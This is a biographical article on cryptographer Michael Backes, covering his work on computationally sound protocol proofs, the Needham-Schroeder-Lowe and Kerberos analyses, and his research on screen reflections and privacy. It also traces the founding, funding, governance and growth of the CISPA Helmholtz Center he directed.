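# Michael Backes: cryptographer and founding director of CISPA

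## Studies, doctorate and IBM, 1998–2005: proving cryptographic protocols secure

Michael Backes, born in 1978, is a German computer scientist who works on cryptography, privacy and the security of software and machine learning. He was the founding director of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, a national research center with 752 employees, according to CISPA's *Governance and Organization*. He and the center agreed to part after a special audit, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported his departure on 24 September 2026. Older biographies, including Academia Europaea's *Michael Backes*, still list him as director.

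Backes comes from Lebach, a town in Saarland, and began to study computer science and mathematics at Saarland University in 1998. According to CISPA, he finished the diploma in computer science in 2001, after five semesters, and the diploma in mathematics and the doctorate a year later. His advisers were Birgit Pfitzmann, a cryptographer, and Harald Ganzinger, a specialist in automated theorem proving. His thesis, which he defended on 15 April 2002, tried to make the methods of automated theorem proving valid by the standards of cryptography. Backes then joined IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, where he worked with Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner until 2005. Some of his work there concerned privacy rules for companies and the security of web services. CISPA's list of his awards includes a 2005 IBM prize for "Linking Formal Verification and Cryptography".

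### Two kinds of proof

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, usually encrypted or signed, meant to achieve a goal such as proving who is at the other end. Researchers have tried to prove such protocols secure since the early 1980s, and for about two decades they used two largely unrelated approaches.

Cryptographers worked in what is now called the computational model. Messages are bit strings, the attacker is any efficient algorithm, and security may fail only with negligible probability, one that eventually drops below 1/Q(k) for every positive polynomial Q, where k is a security parameter such as the key length. A proof in this model is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also break the encryption or signature scheme inside it. The model is realistic, but Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner wrote in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active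 Attacks* (2008) that people who check such proofs by hand take wrong shortcuts, because several machines run at once and their steps can interleave in a huge number of ways. Several fairly small systems had supposedly complete proofs, and other researchers later broke them.

The other camp used the symbolic model, also called the Dolev-Yao model after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. It treats a message as a term, like an expression in algebra, and only the right key can open an encrypted message. One cancellation rule, D(E(m)) = m, describes decryption. Encrypting twice just gives the longer term E(E(m)). Terms count as different unless the rules show they are equal, and anything the attacker cannot derive by the rules counts as completely secret. Because the model involves no probability, a program can search through the cases. But nobody had shown that real encryption behaves this way. Real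 ciphertexts reveal roughly how long the message is, for instance, and a secure scheme turns the same message into a different ciphertext each time. Backes and his co-authors knew of no protocol with a symbolic proof that had been broken when implemented with provably secure cryptography, though one could construct artificial counterexamples.

Computational soundness closes this gap. It means that a proof in the symbolic model also holds in the computational model. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved the first such result in 2000, for symmetric encryption, where both sides share a key. They showed that terms which look alike symbolically are also computationally indistinguishable. But their result covered attackers who only listen. Most attacks on protocols, including those that designers worry about most, involve altering, replaying or redirecting messages. Pfitzmann and Waidner had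 meanwhile taken the opposite approach, starting with a general definition of what it means for one interactive system to implement another securely, and Backes took up their framework.

In his thesis, *Cryptographically sound analysis of security protocols* (2002), Backes began by deriving secure implementations from abstract specifications. He used bisimulation, which matches the states of two systems and checks that equal inputs preserve the match and produce equal outputs. His main example was a system that delivers secret messages in the right order, which he verified with the theorem prover PVS. He presented this as the first machine-aided and cryptographically sound proof of a cryptographic protocol. He also showed that integrity properties, liveness (something good eventually happens) and non-interference (one user's actions do not influence what another sees) carry over from specification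 to implementation. For liveness and non-interference, this required new definitions that allow for polynomial running times and small error probabilities.

The thesis did not yet provide the components needed to build new protocols. A secure channel is an abstraction of a finished service, whereas a protocol designer wants encryption and signatures as separate parts that can be placed one inside the other.

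### Reactive simulatability

The definition behind both the thesis and the toolbox is reactive simulatability. Take a real system, with its actual cryptography, and an idealized version that is secure by construction. The real system is secure if whatever an attacker can do to it could also be done to the idealized one. As a formula, leaving aside the choice of which machines the attacker controls:

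Real ≥ Ideal ⇔ for all H and A₁ there is an A₂ such that view(H, Real, A₁) ≈ view(H, Ideal, A₂)

H stands for all honest users together, A₁ for an attacker on the real system and A₂ for an attacker on the ideal one, all running in polynomial time. The view of H is everything the users see during a run. The sign ≈ means that no efficient algorithm, given one of the two views, can tell which system it came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Since H is arbitrary, it can include any protocol built on top of the system.

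The notion is useful in practice because of a composition theorem. A larger system can be designed and proved secure with the ideal part inside, and it stays secure when the real part replaces the ideal one. Ran Canetti arrived at essentially the same notion, and his *Universally Composable Security* (2001) gave it the name that is more common today.

### The cryptographic library of 2003

In *A Universally Composable Cryptographic Library*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2003) presented a library covering public-key encryption, signatures, lists, application data and nonces (fresh random numbers used only once). Its novelty was that it combined security against active attackers with free nesting of operations. Earlier abstractions either merged encryption and signing into a single channel or revealed to the attacker the structure of every term an honest user built, which is useless when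 the outer encryption is meant to hide what is inside.

A protocol on top of the library issues commands, such as "make a nonce" or "encrypt this list under that key", and gets back a handle, a local number for the result, so it never works with a ciphertext directly. A handle points to a term in the ideal version and to a bit string in the real version, but the commands are the same, so the same protocol runs on either. For example, if user u wants to send v a signed message m with a nonce, plus a second nonce, all encrypted for v, this takes nine commands, from storing m to sending the result. The attacker learns nothing before the last command.

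In the ideal version, a single incorruptible machine, the trusted host, keeps a database. Each entry has a type, pointers to its parts, a length, and a handle for every participant who knows it. To encrypt, the host adds an entry of type "ciphertext" that points to the key and the plaintext, without doing any cryptography. Someone can decrypt it only with handles to both the ciphertext and the secret key. The host checks a signature by looking it up in the database, and sends a message by giving the recipient a handle. On an insecure channel, the attacker gets the handle and decides what to deliver.

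In the real version, each participant has a machine and a database of actual keys and ciphertexts. The encryption scheme must satisfy IND-CCA2, the standard requirement that an attacker cannot tell which of two equally long messages a ciphertext contains, even if he can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Signatures must be unforgeable even after the attacker has obtained signatures on messages of his choice. As further precautions, every object carries a tag with its type, so that nobody can pass off a signature as a key, and every signature carries the public key that verifies it. Without that public key, an attacker might construct a key pair under which an honest person's signature also verifies, and so appear to have signed a message he never saw.

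The idealization also had to depart from the textbook symbolic model. *A Composable Cryptographic Library with Nested Operations* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) lists the differences: the ideal attacker learns the length of encrypted messages, encrypting the same message twice creates two entries, a signature may reveal how many signatures came before it, and users may not send secret keys over the network.

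Proving the real version as secure as the ideal one required constructing a simulator, an algorithm that translates in both directions between the trusted host and a real attacker.

- When an honest user sends something, the simulator gets a handle from the host and has to hand the attacker a convincing bit string. It takes the term apart and rebuilds it with real cryptography. If it meets a ciphertext for an honest recipient, it can find out only the length of the plaintext, so it encrypts a fixed dummy message of that length. IND-CCA2 is what keeps the attacker from noticing.
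- When the attacker sends a bit string, the simulator parses it and enters the matching term in the host's database. One case has no match, a forged signature on a new message. There the simulator gives up, which is harmless, because an attacker who caused this with more than negligible probability would have broken the signature scheme.

The resulting theorem is Real ≥ Ideal for every admissible choice of encryption scheme, signature scheme and number of users. The proof is long (the full version of the paper ran to 68 pages), and Backes and his coauthors did it by hand, with the same risks they had complained about in other people's proofs. They acknowledged this, reported that they had found errors along the way and asked readers to double-check. They argued that this proof has to be done only once, after which many protocol proofs can rely on it. That is reasonable, although a mistake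 in the one proof would affect everything built on it.

### The Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol

Backes and Pfitzmann tested the library on the most famous example in the field. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published a protocol in 1978 by which two parties convince each other of their identity. Gavin Lowe found an attack on it in the 1990s with a model checker, a program that searches through a system's possible states, and repaired it by adding one name. The repaired protocol has three messages, where Eᵥ(…) means encryption under v's public key and Nᵤ is a nonce that u has chosen:

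1. u → v: Eᵥ(Nᵤ, u)
2. v → u: Eᵤ(Nᵤ, Nᵥ, v)
3. u → v: Eᵥ(Nᵥ)

Only v can open the opening message, so a reply that contains Nᵤ should come from v, and only u can open that reply, so the return of Nᵥ should come from u. In the original version the second message was Eᵤ(Nᵤ, Nᵥ), without the name v. Suppose now that u starts a perfectly ordinary session with a dishonest participant a:

1. u sends a the message Eₐ(Nᵤ, u).
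2. a decrypts it, encrypts the contents again for v and sends Eᵥ(Nᵤ, u), posing as u.
3. v answers with Eᵤ(Nᵤ, Nᵥ). a cannot read this, but forwards it to u as if it were a's own reply.
4. u finds Nᵤ inside, takes the message as a's answer, and returns the other nonce as Eₐ(Nᵥ).
5. a now knows Nᵥ and sends v the message Eᵥ(Nᵥ). v concludes that u is at the other end, though u never contacted v.

With Lowe's repair, u opens the forwarded reply, reads the name v where a should stand, and stops.

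Lowe and others had proved the repaired protocol secure only in the symbolic model. Backes and Pfitzmann proved it secure in the computational model too, against active attackers who run any number of sessions at once, provided that the public-key encryption is IND-CCA2 secure and carries the library's tags. Specifically, they showed that if v finishes a session believing that its partner is u, and both are honest, then u had earlier started a session with v. This is always true with the ideal library and fails with only negligible probability with the real one.

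Their argument works backwards through the messages. If v accepts, v has received its own nonce Nᵥ back. Only u and v knew the nonce, so u must have built that last message, which u does only after receiving a suitable second message. v must have built the second message, which contains v's name, and u had checked that name against its supposed partner. Hence u was indeed talking to v. The original protocol cannot support this step. The whole proof is done in the ideal library, where there are no probabilities to track, and the composition theorem carries the result over to the real library.

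Bogdan Warinschi independently proved the protocol secure at about the same time, working directly in the computational model. His result is in some ways stronger. The property that Backes and Pfitzmann proved allows replays, in which v finishes several sessions although u started only one. They described a simple fix but left its proof for later, while Warinschi covered freshness and mutual authentication. He also showed that a weaker kind of encryption, secure only against attackers who cannot ask for decryptions, is not enough. With such encryption, a in the attack above might be able to change the v inside a ciphertext to an a without reading the rest, which would defeat Lowe's repair. The advantage of the library proof was its form, which was simple enough for automated tools and reusable for other protocols. Backes soon applied the same method to another classic protocol in *A Cryptographically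 Sound Dolev-Yao Style Security Proof of the Otway-Rees Protocol*.

### Where the method fails

Backes and his co-authors extended the library to symmetric encryption and message authentication. They also proved that two very common operations did not fit, so the library could not be extended to cover everything that protocol-checking tools can handle.

One is XOR, which compares two bit strings position by position and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Backes and Pfitzmann published the result in 2005 in *Limits of the Cryptographic Realization of Dolev-Yao-Style XOR*. For example, with four-bit strings, an attacker picks m₁ = 0110 and m₂ = 0011 and sends an honest user their XOR, 0101. The user, who also knows both strings, XORs the message with m₁ and gets m₂. In the ideal system, the simulator receives only 0101 and has to enter a term for it. But other pairs also produce 0101, such as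 1111 and 1010, and with long strings the simulator will almost certainly pick a wrong one. The host then holds the symbols for 1111, 1010 and 0110 XORed together, which no rule of algebra reduces to m₂. The user notices the difference, so the simulation fails.

If the host calculated with the actual bits, the model would no longer be symbolic. To show how large a concession this would be, Backes and Pfitzmann (2009), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao-style XOR*, give a variant in which the attacker sends a random string and the user XORs it with a signature. The host would then have to produce a genuine signature to remain indistinguishable from the real system. They also point out a flaw in the usual symbolic treatment of XOR that is unrelated to simulators. It treats the XOR of two unknown texts as secret, yet a codebreaker can recover two long English texts from their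 XOR. Their positive result covers only attackers who listen without interfering, and even there the ideal attacker must be able to take an XOR apart unless one of its components is random.

The other operation is the hash function, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. Symbolic models treat the fingerprint as a term that nobody can invert. In *Limits of the Reactive Simulatability/UC of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2005) proved that in general no real hash function implements this model under reactive simulatability. This is because a hash commits its sender to a message. Suppose an honest user picks a random message m, sends its hash through the system and later tells the attacker m by some other route. The simulator has to show the attacker a fingerprint before m is revealed, and that fingerprint will almost certainly not match m.

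The model still fails if it gives up secrecy and lets the ideal attacker invert hashes. A real attacker can agree on m with the user and then send its hash. The simulator must enter the term hash(m) but knows only the fingerprint, so it would have to invert the real function, which is infeasible for any function that shortens its input and resists collisions (two messages with the same hash). Forbidding the hashing of application data does not help either, because users can encode the same data in their choice of which nonces to hash from a long list.

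Hashing is still sound if users hash only single nonces, or if one gives up secrecy and allows only terms of bounded size without application data. It is also sound without these restrictions in the random oracle model, an idealization in which everyone computes hashes by querying a shared source of random answers. The simulator acts as that source, so it can choose a fingerprint early and return it when someone later requests the hash of m.

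These results concern reactive simulatability, a demanding definition that requires the symbolic model to be able to replace the real operations in any protocol. A protocol that uses XOR or hashing can still be proved secure by other means. Backes and Pfitzmann explicitly left weaker notions of soundness open. The title page of the revised hash paper, which appeared in February 2006, already gave Backes's address as Saarland University.

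## Professor at Saarland University, 2005–2016: research, grants and the security center of 2011

Backes returned to Saarland University as a professor in 2005. CISPA's *Prof. Dr. Dr. h. c. Michael Backes* gives his age when appointed as 26, though he turned 27 that January. He moved from an associate to a full professorship in 2006, which may be why the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), in *News 2009* (2009), dates his position to 2006.

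In 2007 the institute made him a Max Planck Fellow, under a new program to bring universities and Max Planck institutes closer together. According to Saarland University's *Michael Backes appointed as a Max Planck Fellow*, he was to lead a small research group on information security and cryptography at the institute for five years, alongside his university duties. He remained a fellow until 2017.

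### Proofs for Kerberos

The protocols in Backes's first proofs were textbook examples. Kerberos is in daily use. It lets people log in once and then reach many servers without sending any of them a password. It is the default login protocol of Microsoft's Active Directory and therefore ships with every major operating system, according to *A reduction-based proof for authentication and session key security in 3-party Kerberos*. In outline, it works like this:

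1. The user's machine contacts an authentication server. The server replies with a fresh key, encrypted under a key derived from the user's password, and with a ticket that contains the same fresh key but that only a second server can open.
2. The machine sends this ticket to the second server, along with a time stamp encrypted under the fresh key, and names the service it wants. It gets back another fresh key and a ticket for that service.
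3. The machine presents the new ticket and another encrypted time stamp to the service. The service opens the ticket, finds the key inside and now shares it with the user.

A Kerberos extension called PKINIT changes only the first exchange, replacing the password with public-key cryptography. Iliano Cervesato, Aaron Jaggard and three colleagues, not including Backes, found a flaw in one of its two modes. The authentication server signed its reply, but the signed part did not identify who had made the request. A dishonest user could intercept another user's request, submit it under his own name, decrypt the reply and encrypt it again for the victim. He then knew the keys the victim was about to use, and could pose as the servers the victim went on to contact. The attack resembles Lowe's attack on Needham-Schroeder, and the remedy was similar: the server now also signs a checksum of the request.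 The discovery led Microsoft to patch Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows 2003 in August 2005, according to the team's paper, *Breaking and Fixing Public-Key Kerberos*.

The team had checked the repair only in the symbolic model. Backes then joined four of its five members to check it in the computational model. In *Cryptographically Sound Security Proofs for Basic and Public-Key Kerberos* (2006), they used the cryptographic library of 2003 to prove authentication and the secrecy of keys for Kerberos with and without the repaired extension. They called this the first computational verification of such a complex part of an industrial protocol, and presented it that September in Hamburg at ESORICS, a European security conference. Like any proof of a protocol's design, theirs does not cover programming errors in the software that runs the protocol.

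### CoSP

The library had its own commands and handles, so anyone who described protocols in a different language had to write another long soundness proof for that language. Covering x sets of cryptographic operations in y languages took x · y proofs. In 2009 Backes, Dennis Hofheinz and Dominique Unruh published *CoSP: A general framework for computational soundness proofs*, which reduces the number to x + y. For five sets of operations and four languages, that means nine proofs instead of twenty.

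CoSP represents a protocol as a tree, usually an infinite one, in which each path from the root is a possible run. A computation node applies an operation such as encrypting or decrypting, an output node sends a message to the attacker, and an input node receives one. At a control node, the attacker chooses how the run continues. In the Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol, for example, v's part begins with an input node for the first message. A computation node then decrypts the message and branches according to whether decryption succeeded. On the successful branch, further computation nodes create a nonce and encrypt the reply, and an output node sends it.

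The cryptographic operations come in two versions. The symbolic model M consists of constructors that build terms, destructors that take them apart, and rules for what the attacker can derive. The computational implementation A has an actual algorithm for each constructor and destructor. The same tree can therefore run on terms or on bit strings. *Computational Soundness Results for Stateful Applied pi Calculus* (2016) has the resulting definition. A is a computationally sound implementation of M for a class P of protocols if, for every efficient protocol Π in P and every trace property ℘,

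Π satisfies ℘ symbolically ⇒ Π, run with A, satisfies ℘ computationally

A trace property is a statement about individual runs, such as "v never accepts u as its partner unless u started a session with v".

This requirement is weaker than reactive simulatability, so the impossibility results for XOR and hashes do not directly apply. But the definition alone does not give a composition theorem.

To add a language, one defines a translation e from its programs to CoSP trees and proves two facts about it. If a program Π is secure symbolically, so is the tree e(Π). And if the tree is secure computationally, so is the program. Together with the soundness of the operations, this gives a chain:

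Π secure symbolically ⇒ e(Π) secure symbolically ⇒ e(Π) secure computationally ⇒ Π secure computationally

Only the middle step needs cryptography, and researchers have to prove it just once for each set of operations. The other two steps are about the meaning of programs, so a specialist in programming languages can do them without any cryptographic reductions.

Researchers have since connected CoSP to ProVerif, a widely used automatic protocol prover, and to a version of the applied pi calculus, a language for describing communicating processes, that lets processes store data between steps. *Computational Soundness for Dalvik Bytecode* (Backes, Künnemann and Mohammadi, 2016) is a more ambitious case, dealing with the compiled form of Android apps. Tools that look for privacy leaks in apps trace sensitive data through the program. If m is sensitive, they treat f(m) as sensitive too, whatever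 f does. An app that encrypts the address book before sending it over the internet therefore triggers the same warning as one that sends it unencrypted. With a symbolic version of encryption, such tools could distinguish the two.

Real programming languages allow operations that have no meaning for a symbolic term, such as checking whether a ciphertext is an even number. Protocol languages avoid this problem. Earlier soundness results excluded programs with such operations, so an analysis tool would have had to rule them out on every possible branch. Backes and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the operation's result. This is conservative, because a program that is safe whatever the attacker chooses is also safe with the true result. Their theorem covers equivalence, a stronger kind of property than the trace properties above. If two apps look the same to a symbolic attacker, no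 efficient attacker can tell them apart in reality. Existing soundness proofs for individual operations applied to Android apps without additional work. The paper did not include a finished tool. Backes and colleagues wrote that extracting a small enough model from a complex app and passing it to a prover was a difficult task, which they left for another paper.

Backes's work on protocol proofs also won him his best-known early prize, a place on the TR35, *Technology Review* magazine's annual list of 35 innovators under 35. He received it in 2009, though some biographies say 2008. MIT News (2009) announced that year's list, chosen from more than 300 nominees. A blog's copy of the full list, *35 best innovators of 2009* (2009), has the same top two, Kevin Fu and José Gómez-Márquez, and includes Backes, aged 31, for "Proving that Internet security protocols can really be trusted". MPI-SWS overstated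 what his group's software could do when it said the software could prove in less than a second whether an internet protocol was "truly secure". Such a program works in the symbolic model, and its result is only as reliable as the soundness proof and the assumptions about encryption behind it.

### Attacks, programmers and privacy

In *Interview Professor Michael Backes*, a 2013 interview with the German government, he described IT security as a cross-cutting discipline linked to almost every other part of computer science. By then, his own work had spread well beyond proofs.

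Some of Backes's research dealt with weaknesses that no protocol proof would cover. In *Compromising Reflections* (2008), Backes, Markus Dürmuth and Dominique Unruh showed that a spy can read a computer screen from its reflection in nearby objects. They pointed telescopes and cameras at eyeglasses, teapots, spoons, plastic bottles and the user's eye. With ordinary equipment costing less than $1,500, they could read small fonts from up to 10 meters away. More expensive equipment worked from over 30 meters, about the distance to a building across the street.

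The authors also worked out the attack's theoretical limits, one of which is diffraction. A telescope with an opening of diameter D cannot distinguish two points separated by an angle of less than about 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light. A curved object such as a teapot reflects a tiny image of the screen, and a spy twice as far away needs an opening twice as wide to read the same text. The method also needs a clear line of sight to the reflecting object, so closing the curtains prevents it. When the university announced its new competence center a few years later, the press photo at idw's *Saarbrücker Informatik bekommt neues Kompetenzzentrum* showed Backes working on how to spy on screens.

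In another study, Yasemin Acar, Backes and four colleagues at Saarland University and the University of Maryland looked for the cause of insecure software in how programmers work. For *You Get Where You're Looking For*, published in 2016, they first asked 295 Android app developers where they turned for help with security problems. They then had 54 developers, both students and professionals, write security-related code under time pressure in a laboratory. One group could use only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, another only the official Android documentation, and a third only books. The rest could use whatever they liked.

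Participants with only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those with the documentation or books, but those with the documentation wrote significantly less working code. According to the NSA (2017), the documentation group also took longest and found its material hard to use. The NSA also said that books offered a good balance, although only one participant chose to use one. The quality of the forum helps explain the result. Of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened, only 25% helped with the task and only 17% contained secure code.

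The experiment was small, with 54 people in four groups, and working to a deadline in a laboratory differs from a normal working day. The researchers therefore also examined 200,000 apps from Google's app store. Of these, 93.6% used at least one of the programming functions from the experiment, and many contained the same mistakes. This shows that the mistakes are common in practice, but not that Stack Overflow caused them.

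The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, awarded the study its fifth annual prize for the best scientific cybersecurity paper. The agency chose it from 38 nominations, according to SoS-VO's *Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Archives*. The authors presented their work at the award ceremony in late October 2017. The NSA misstated the title slightly in its announcement, as "You Get What You're Looking For".

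A third line of research concerned privacy. CISPA lists *AnoA* (2013), a framework for measuring how well a communication system hides who is talking to whom. It takes over an idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Suppose that either u or v has sent a message, and an attacker tries to guess which. The system protects the sender up to ε and δ if, for every efficient attacker,

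Pr[attacker guesses u | u sent it] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attacker guesses u | v sent it] + δ

When both numbers are close to zero, the guess hardly depends on who sent the message. The follow-up *MATor(s)* (2014) applied this kind of measurement to Tor, a network that hides its users by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Tor chooses fast computers more often, which concentrates traffic on them. The method calculates how much anonymity remains if an attacker controls part of the network.

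In 2017, Backes and his co-authors Manuel Barbosa, Dario Fiore and Raphael Reischuk received the 2016 award of the French data protection authority CNIL and the research institute Inria for another privacy paper, *ADSNARK*. The paper, listed in CISPA's *Curriculum Vitae*, is about proofs on authenticated data. For instance, an electricity meter can sign its readings. The customer then calculates the bill and proves to the supplier that it follows from genuine readings, without revealing when the household used power.

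Backes chaired program committees of leading security conferences, including the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2013 and 2014, and received IEEE community service awards in 2011 and 2014. He won Saarland University's computer science teaching award in 2007, 2009 and 2014. In 2014 he became the youngest member so far of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences.

### The competence center of 2011

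CISPA began as one of three winners of a federal competition. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research wanted to concentrate Germany's scattered IT security expertise in a few places. According to TU Darmstadt's *EC SPRIDE*, the ministry expected applicants to already have a regional core of researchers and the necessary infrastructure. On 28 February 2011, Eric Bodden, who had coordinated the Darmstadt bid, announced in *TU Darmstadt wins BMBF Competence Center for IT Security* that Darmstadt, Karlsruhe and Saarbrücken had won.

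The funding was for four years at first, according to KIT's *Startschuss für Kompetenzzentrum IT-Sicherheit* (2011). In a flyer of March 2014, *Competence Centres for IT Security Research*, the ministry put the total at €17.2 million and assigned each center a part of the problem:

| Center | City | Focus | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC SPRIDE | Darmstadt | Designing software to be secure from the start | €7.6 million |
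| CISPA | Saarbrücken | Analyzing the security of existing and new systems | €5.6 million |
| KASTEL | Karlsruhe | Integrating protections into whole applications, such as smart power supply | €4 million |

CISPA then stood for Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability. Saarland University ran it together with three other research institutes on its campus: the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, MPI-SWS and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Having all four on one campus fitted the ministry's conditions well. The center mainly studied reliable and secure computer systems, free but responsible interaction online, and the protection of personal data.

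Backes was the center's scientific director from the start. Kevin Streit, a computer scientist who had first trained as an IT specialist, helped shape the center from the beginning, according to CISPA, and later became its chief operating officer. The ministry's flyer listed Sebastian Gerling as the center's contact person. By October 2017 the center had 140 employees, as Saarland Informatics Campus reported in *Das neue Helmholtz-Zentrum lockt IT-Experten ins Saarland* (2017).

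### Research grants

In 2009 Backes received his first large European grant, an individual Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) for a project called END2END Security. Starting Grants support promising researchers early in their careers.

In December 2013 he won a second, much larger grant with Peter Druschel and Rupak Majumdar of MPI-SWS and Gerhard Weikum of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. This ERC Synergy Grant was worth roughly €10 million, nearly twice the federal funding for the whole competence center. About 450 other applications had competed, according to Saarland University's *Towards a better Internet* (2013), and only a handful of groups succeeded.

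The project's name, imPACT, stands for four goals, and each professor took the lead on one. Backes, the project's spokesperson, worked on privacy. Druschel looked for ways to hold users and providers accountable for misconduct. Majumdar worked on compliance, meaning mathematical guarantees that online services respect users' preferences, their own policies and the law. Weikum studied trust, which here meant testing whether information on the internet is reliable.

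These goals conflict. A system that makes people anonymous also protects those who abuse it, and the reliability of a claim is hard to judge when nobody knows who made it. Saarland University quoted Backes as saying that none of the four had a satisfactory solution. The announcement came half a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, and Backes cited the affair as proof of how easily someone can link personal data from unrelated sources. The NSA honored his study of programmers four years later.

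His third major grant, from the German Research Foundation (DFG), also concerned privacy. It funded a Collaborative Research Center, a long-term program in which many groups work on a common problem. The center in Saarbrücken was called Methods and Tools for Understanding and Controlling Privacy. From 2016, Backes was its speaker, who represents and coordinates the program. CISPA lists both this center and the Starting Grant without amounts.

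## The Helmholtz center, 2017–2025: a national institute and a turn to machine learning

The competence center of 2011 was part of a university and depended on project grants that lasted only a few years. In 2017 the federal government and Saarland decided to replace it with a Helmholtz center, a permanent national institute. The Helmholtz Association is Germany's largest research organization, and its centers work on long-term problems in fields such as energy, health and the environment. In 2018 it reported having 18 centers, more than 39,000 employees and an annual budget of €4.5 billion (Helmholtz Association, 2018).

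A Helmholtz center receives institutional funding, which pays for the institute as a whole and does not end when a project does. CISPA is also a separate company, owned by the governments that fund it. Backes, who had led a center within the university, now ran a company and answered to two governments.

### From announcement to membership

The Helmholtz center was first announced in February 2017, according to Ruffing's (2018) timeline in *Helmholtz Center for Information Security (CISPA)*. On 15 March, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, then head of Saarland's government, presented the plan at a press conference. Ruffing (2017) reported in *Largest research centre for IT security comes to Saarbrücken* that the competence center would merge into the new one, with Backes as founding director. Johanna Wanka, the federal research minister, justified the choice by citing the existing center's performance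 and international reputation.

On 13 December 2017 Backes signed the founding documents with Kramp-Karrenbauer and representatives of the federal research ministry and the Helmholtz Association, according to *We · are · founded!* (Ruffing, 2017). The new company's name included "i.G.", a German abbreviation for "being founded", because it was not yet a member of the association. It first had to pass a scientific evaluation, which it did in spring 2018. The existing Helmholtz centers voted to admit it on 11 September. In November Backes and the president of Saarland University signed an agreement on how their institutions would work together, and in December the new supervisory board was formally established.

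CISPA joined the Helmholtz Association on 1 January 2019. The association counted it as its 19th center, though CISPA called itself the 18th in its 2025 press releases.

### Owners and oversight

CISPA is a non-profit limited company. Its shareholders, the federal government and Saarland, provide 90 and 10 percent of its institutional funding, respectively. In 2025 the federal government contributed about €50.6 million and Saarland €5.6 million, according to CISPA's accounts for that year, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Project grants added €10.7 million, so roughly five-sixths of the grant income was institutional.

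Backes, who chaired the management and was scientific director, shared responsibility for the company with Kevin Streit, who became chief operating officer in November 2021. A supervisory board checks whether the management acts lawfully and economically, and decides on general research goals and basic financial questions. CISPA's *Bericht zum Public Corporate Governance Kodex des Bundes*, a report on how the company follows the federal code for state-owned firms, describes these powers. The board's unpaid members include Saarland's minister-president, a representative of the federal government, and outside scientists and managers.

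This oversight was fairly light. The board met twice in 2024. The federal code recommends quarterly meetings but allows publicly funded institutions to hold fewer, and CISPA argued that two were enough because the management also sent the board quarterly reports. The board had no audit committee, which the code recommends for larger companies. It also apparently had no chair for two years. The chair Ina Schieferdecker, a department head at the research ministry, left in November 2023, and CISPA's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023* lists the position as vacant from then. The next chair in the accounts is Karl-Eugen Huthmacher, a former state secretary at the same ministry, who took over on 17 November 2025. Anke Rehlinger, the minister-president, was deputy chair throughout.

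### The growth plan

CISPA's *Dr. Kevin Streit* mentions an eight-year growth plan drawn up in 2019. The target was up to 800 employees by 2026, according to the Helmholtz Association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center*. CISPA started with about 200. The association's press releases call the 200 "employees" in one place and researchers in another, but employees is more plausible, since the competence center had a staff of 140 a year earlier.

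CISPA's accounts show what followed:

| Year | Employees | Leading scientists | Institutional funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 446 | 35 | €31.0 million |
| 2023 | 542 | 40 | €38.8 million |
| 2024 | 652 | 41 | €47.4 million |
| 2025 | 705 | 43 | €56.3 million |

(The employee figures for 2022 and 2024 are calculated from the growth in the following year.)

CISPA listed 752 employees in 2026, within 6% of its target. This figure counts people rather than full-time positions, and in 2025 an average of 114 employees were student assistants. CISPA also found it easier to add staff than leading scientists, who head research groups. It had about 13 employees per leading scientist in 2022 and 16 in 2025. Seven leading scientists arrived in 2025, but five left.

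CISPA's grants totaled €67.0 million in 2025. For 2026, it expected to need €79.0 million from all sources, including €59.2 million for staff. But institutional funding was due to level off that year, and the management warned that CISPA would have to plan for stability instead of growth. The funders had approved another €40 million for the period up to 2030, which was expected to start a new phase of growth.

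Part of the recent increase was for artificial intelligence. In 2023 CISPA began a pilot program on cybersecurity and AI, which brought it about €9.8 million in 2025. The funders waited until June 2025 to make the program permanent, at the reduced amount of €7.35 million a year. Because of the uncertainty, CISPA could not spend all the money in time.

Saarland alone is to fund the center's new home, a research campus in the nearby town of St. Ingbert, as an exception to the 90/10 split. It is to provide up to €350 million, more than six times CISPA's institutional funding for 2025. The federal and state governments agreed to this in December 2024, according to CISPA's *A milestone for Saarland* (2025). Construction began in October 2025, and the campus is supposed to open in 2029. The construction company Peter Gross Bau also agreed to build a privately financed innovation campus with about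 600 workplaces for start-ups and joint projects with industry.

### Research standing and the Stanford partnership

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. CORE, a ranking of these conferences by an Australasian association of computer science departments, gives its top grade, A*, to only a small share of them. In 2025, CISPA researchers published 264 conference papers, 179 of them (68%) at A* conferences. In 2024, they published 290, with 172 (59%) at A* conferences.

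The share is high and rose, but it depends only on where papers appear, so a paper that nobody cites counts as much as an influential one. The total also grows with the institute. CISPA had about 4.2 A* papers per leading scientist in both years. At the six main conferences in security and cryptography, its core subjects, the number of CISPA papers fell slightly, from 86 to 81.

From 4 to 6 June 2025, an expert panel commissioned by the Helmholtz Association visited Saarbrücken to review CISPA. It gave the center the highest rating, "Outstanding", in all three categories, which were scientific achievement, originality and international competitiveness, as Theobald (2025) reported in *CISPA Rated „Outstanding!“ in All Categories by International Review Panel*, a CISPA press release. The review was meant to prepare CISPA for the association's regular funding system, which funds centers through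 joint research programs. Until then, CISPA's funding had followed its own growth plan.

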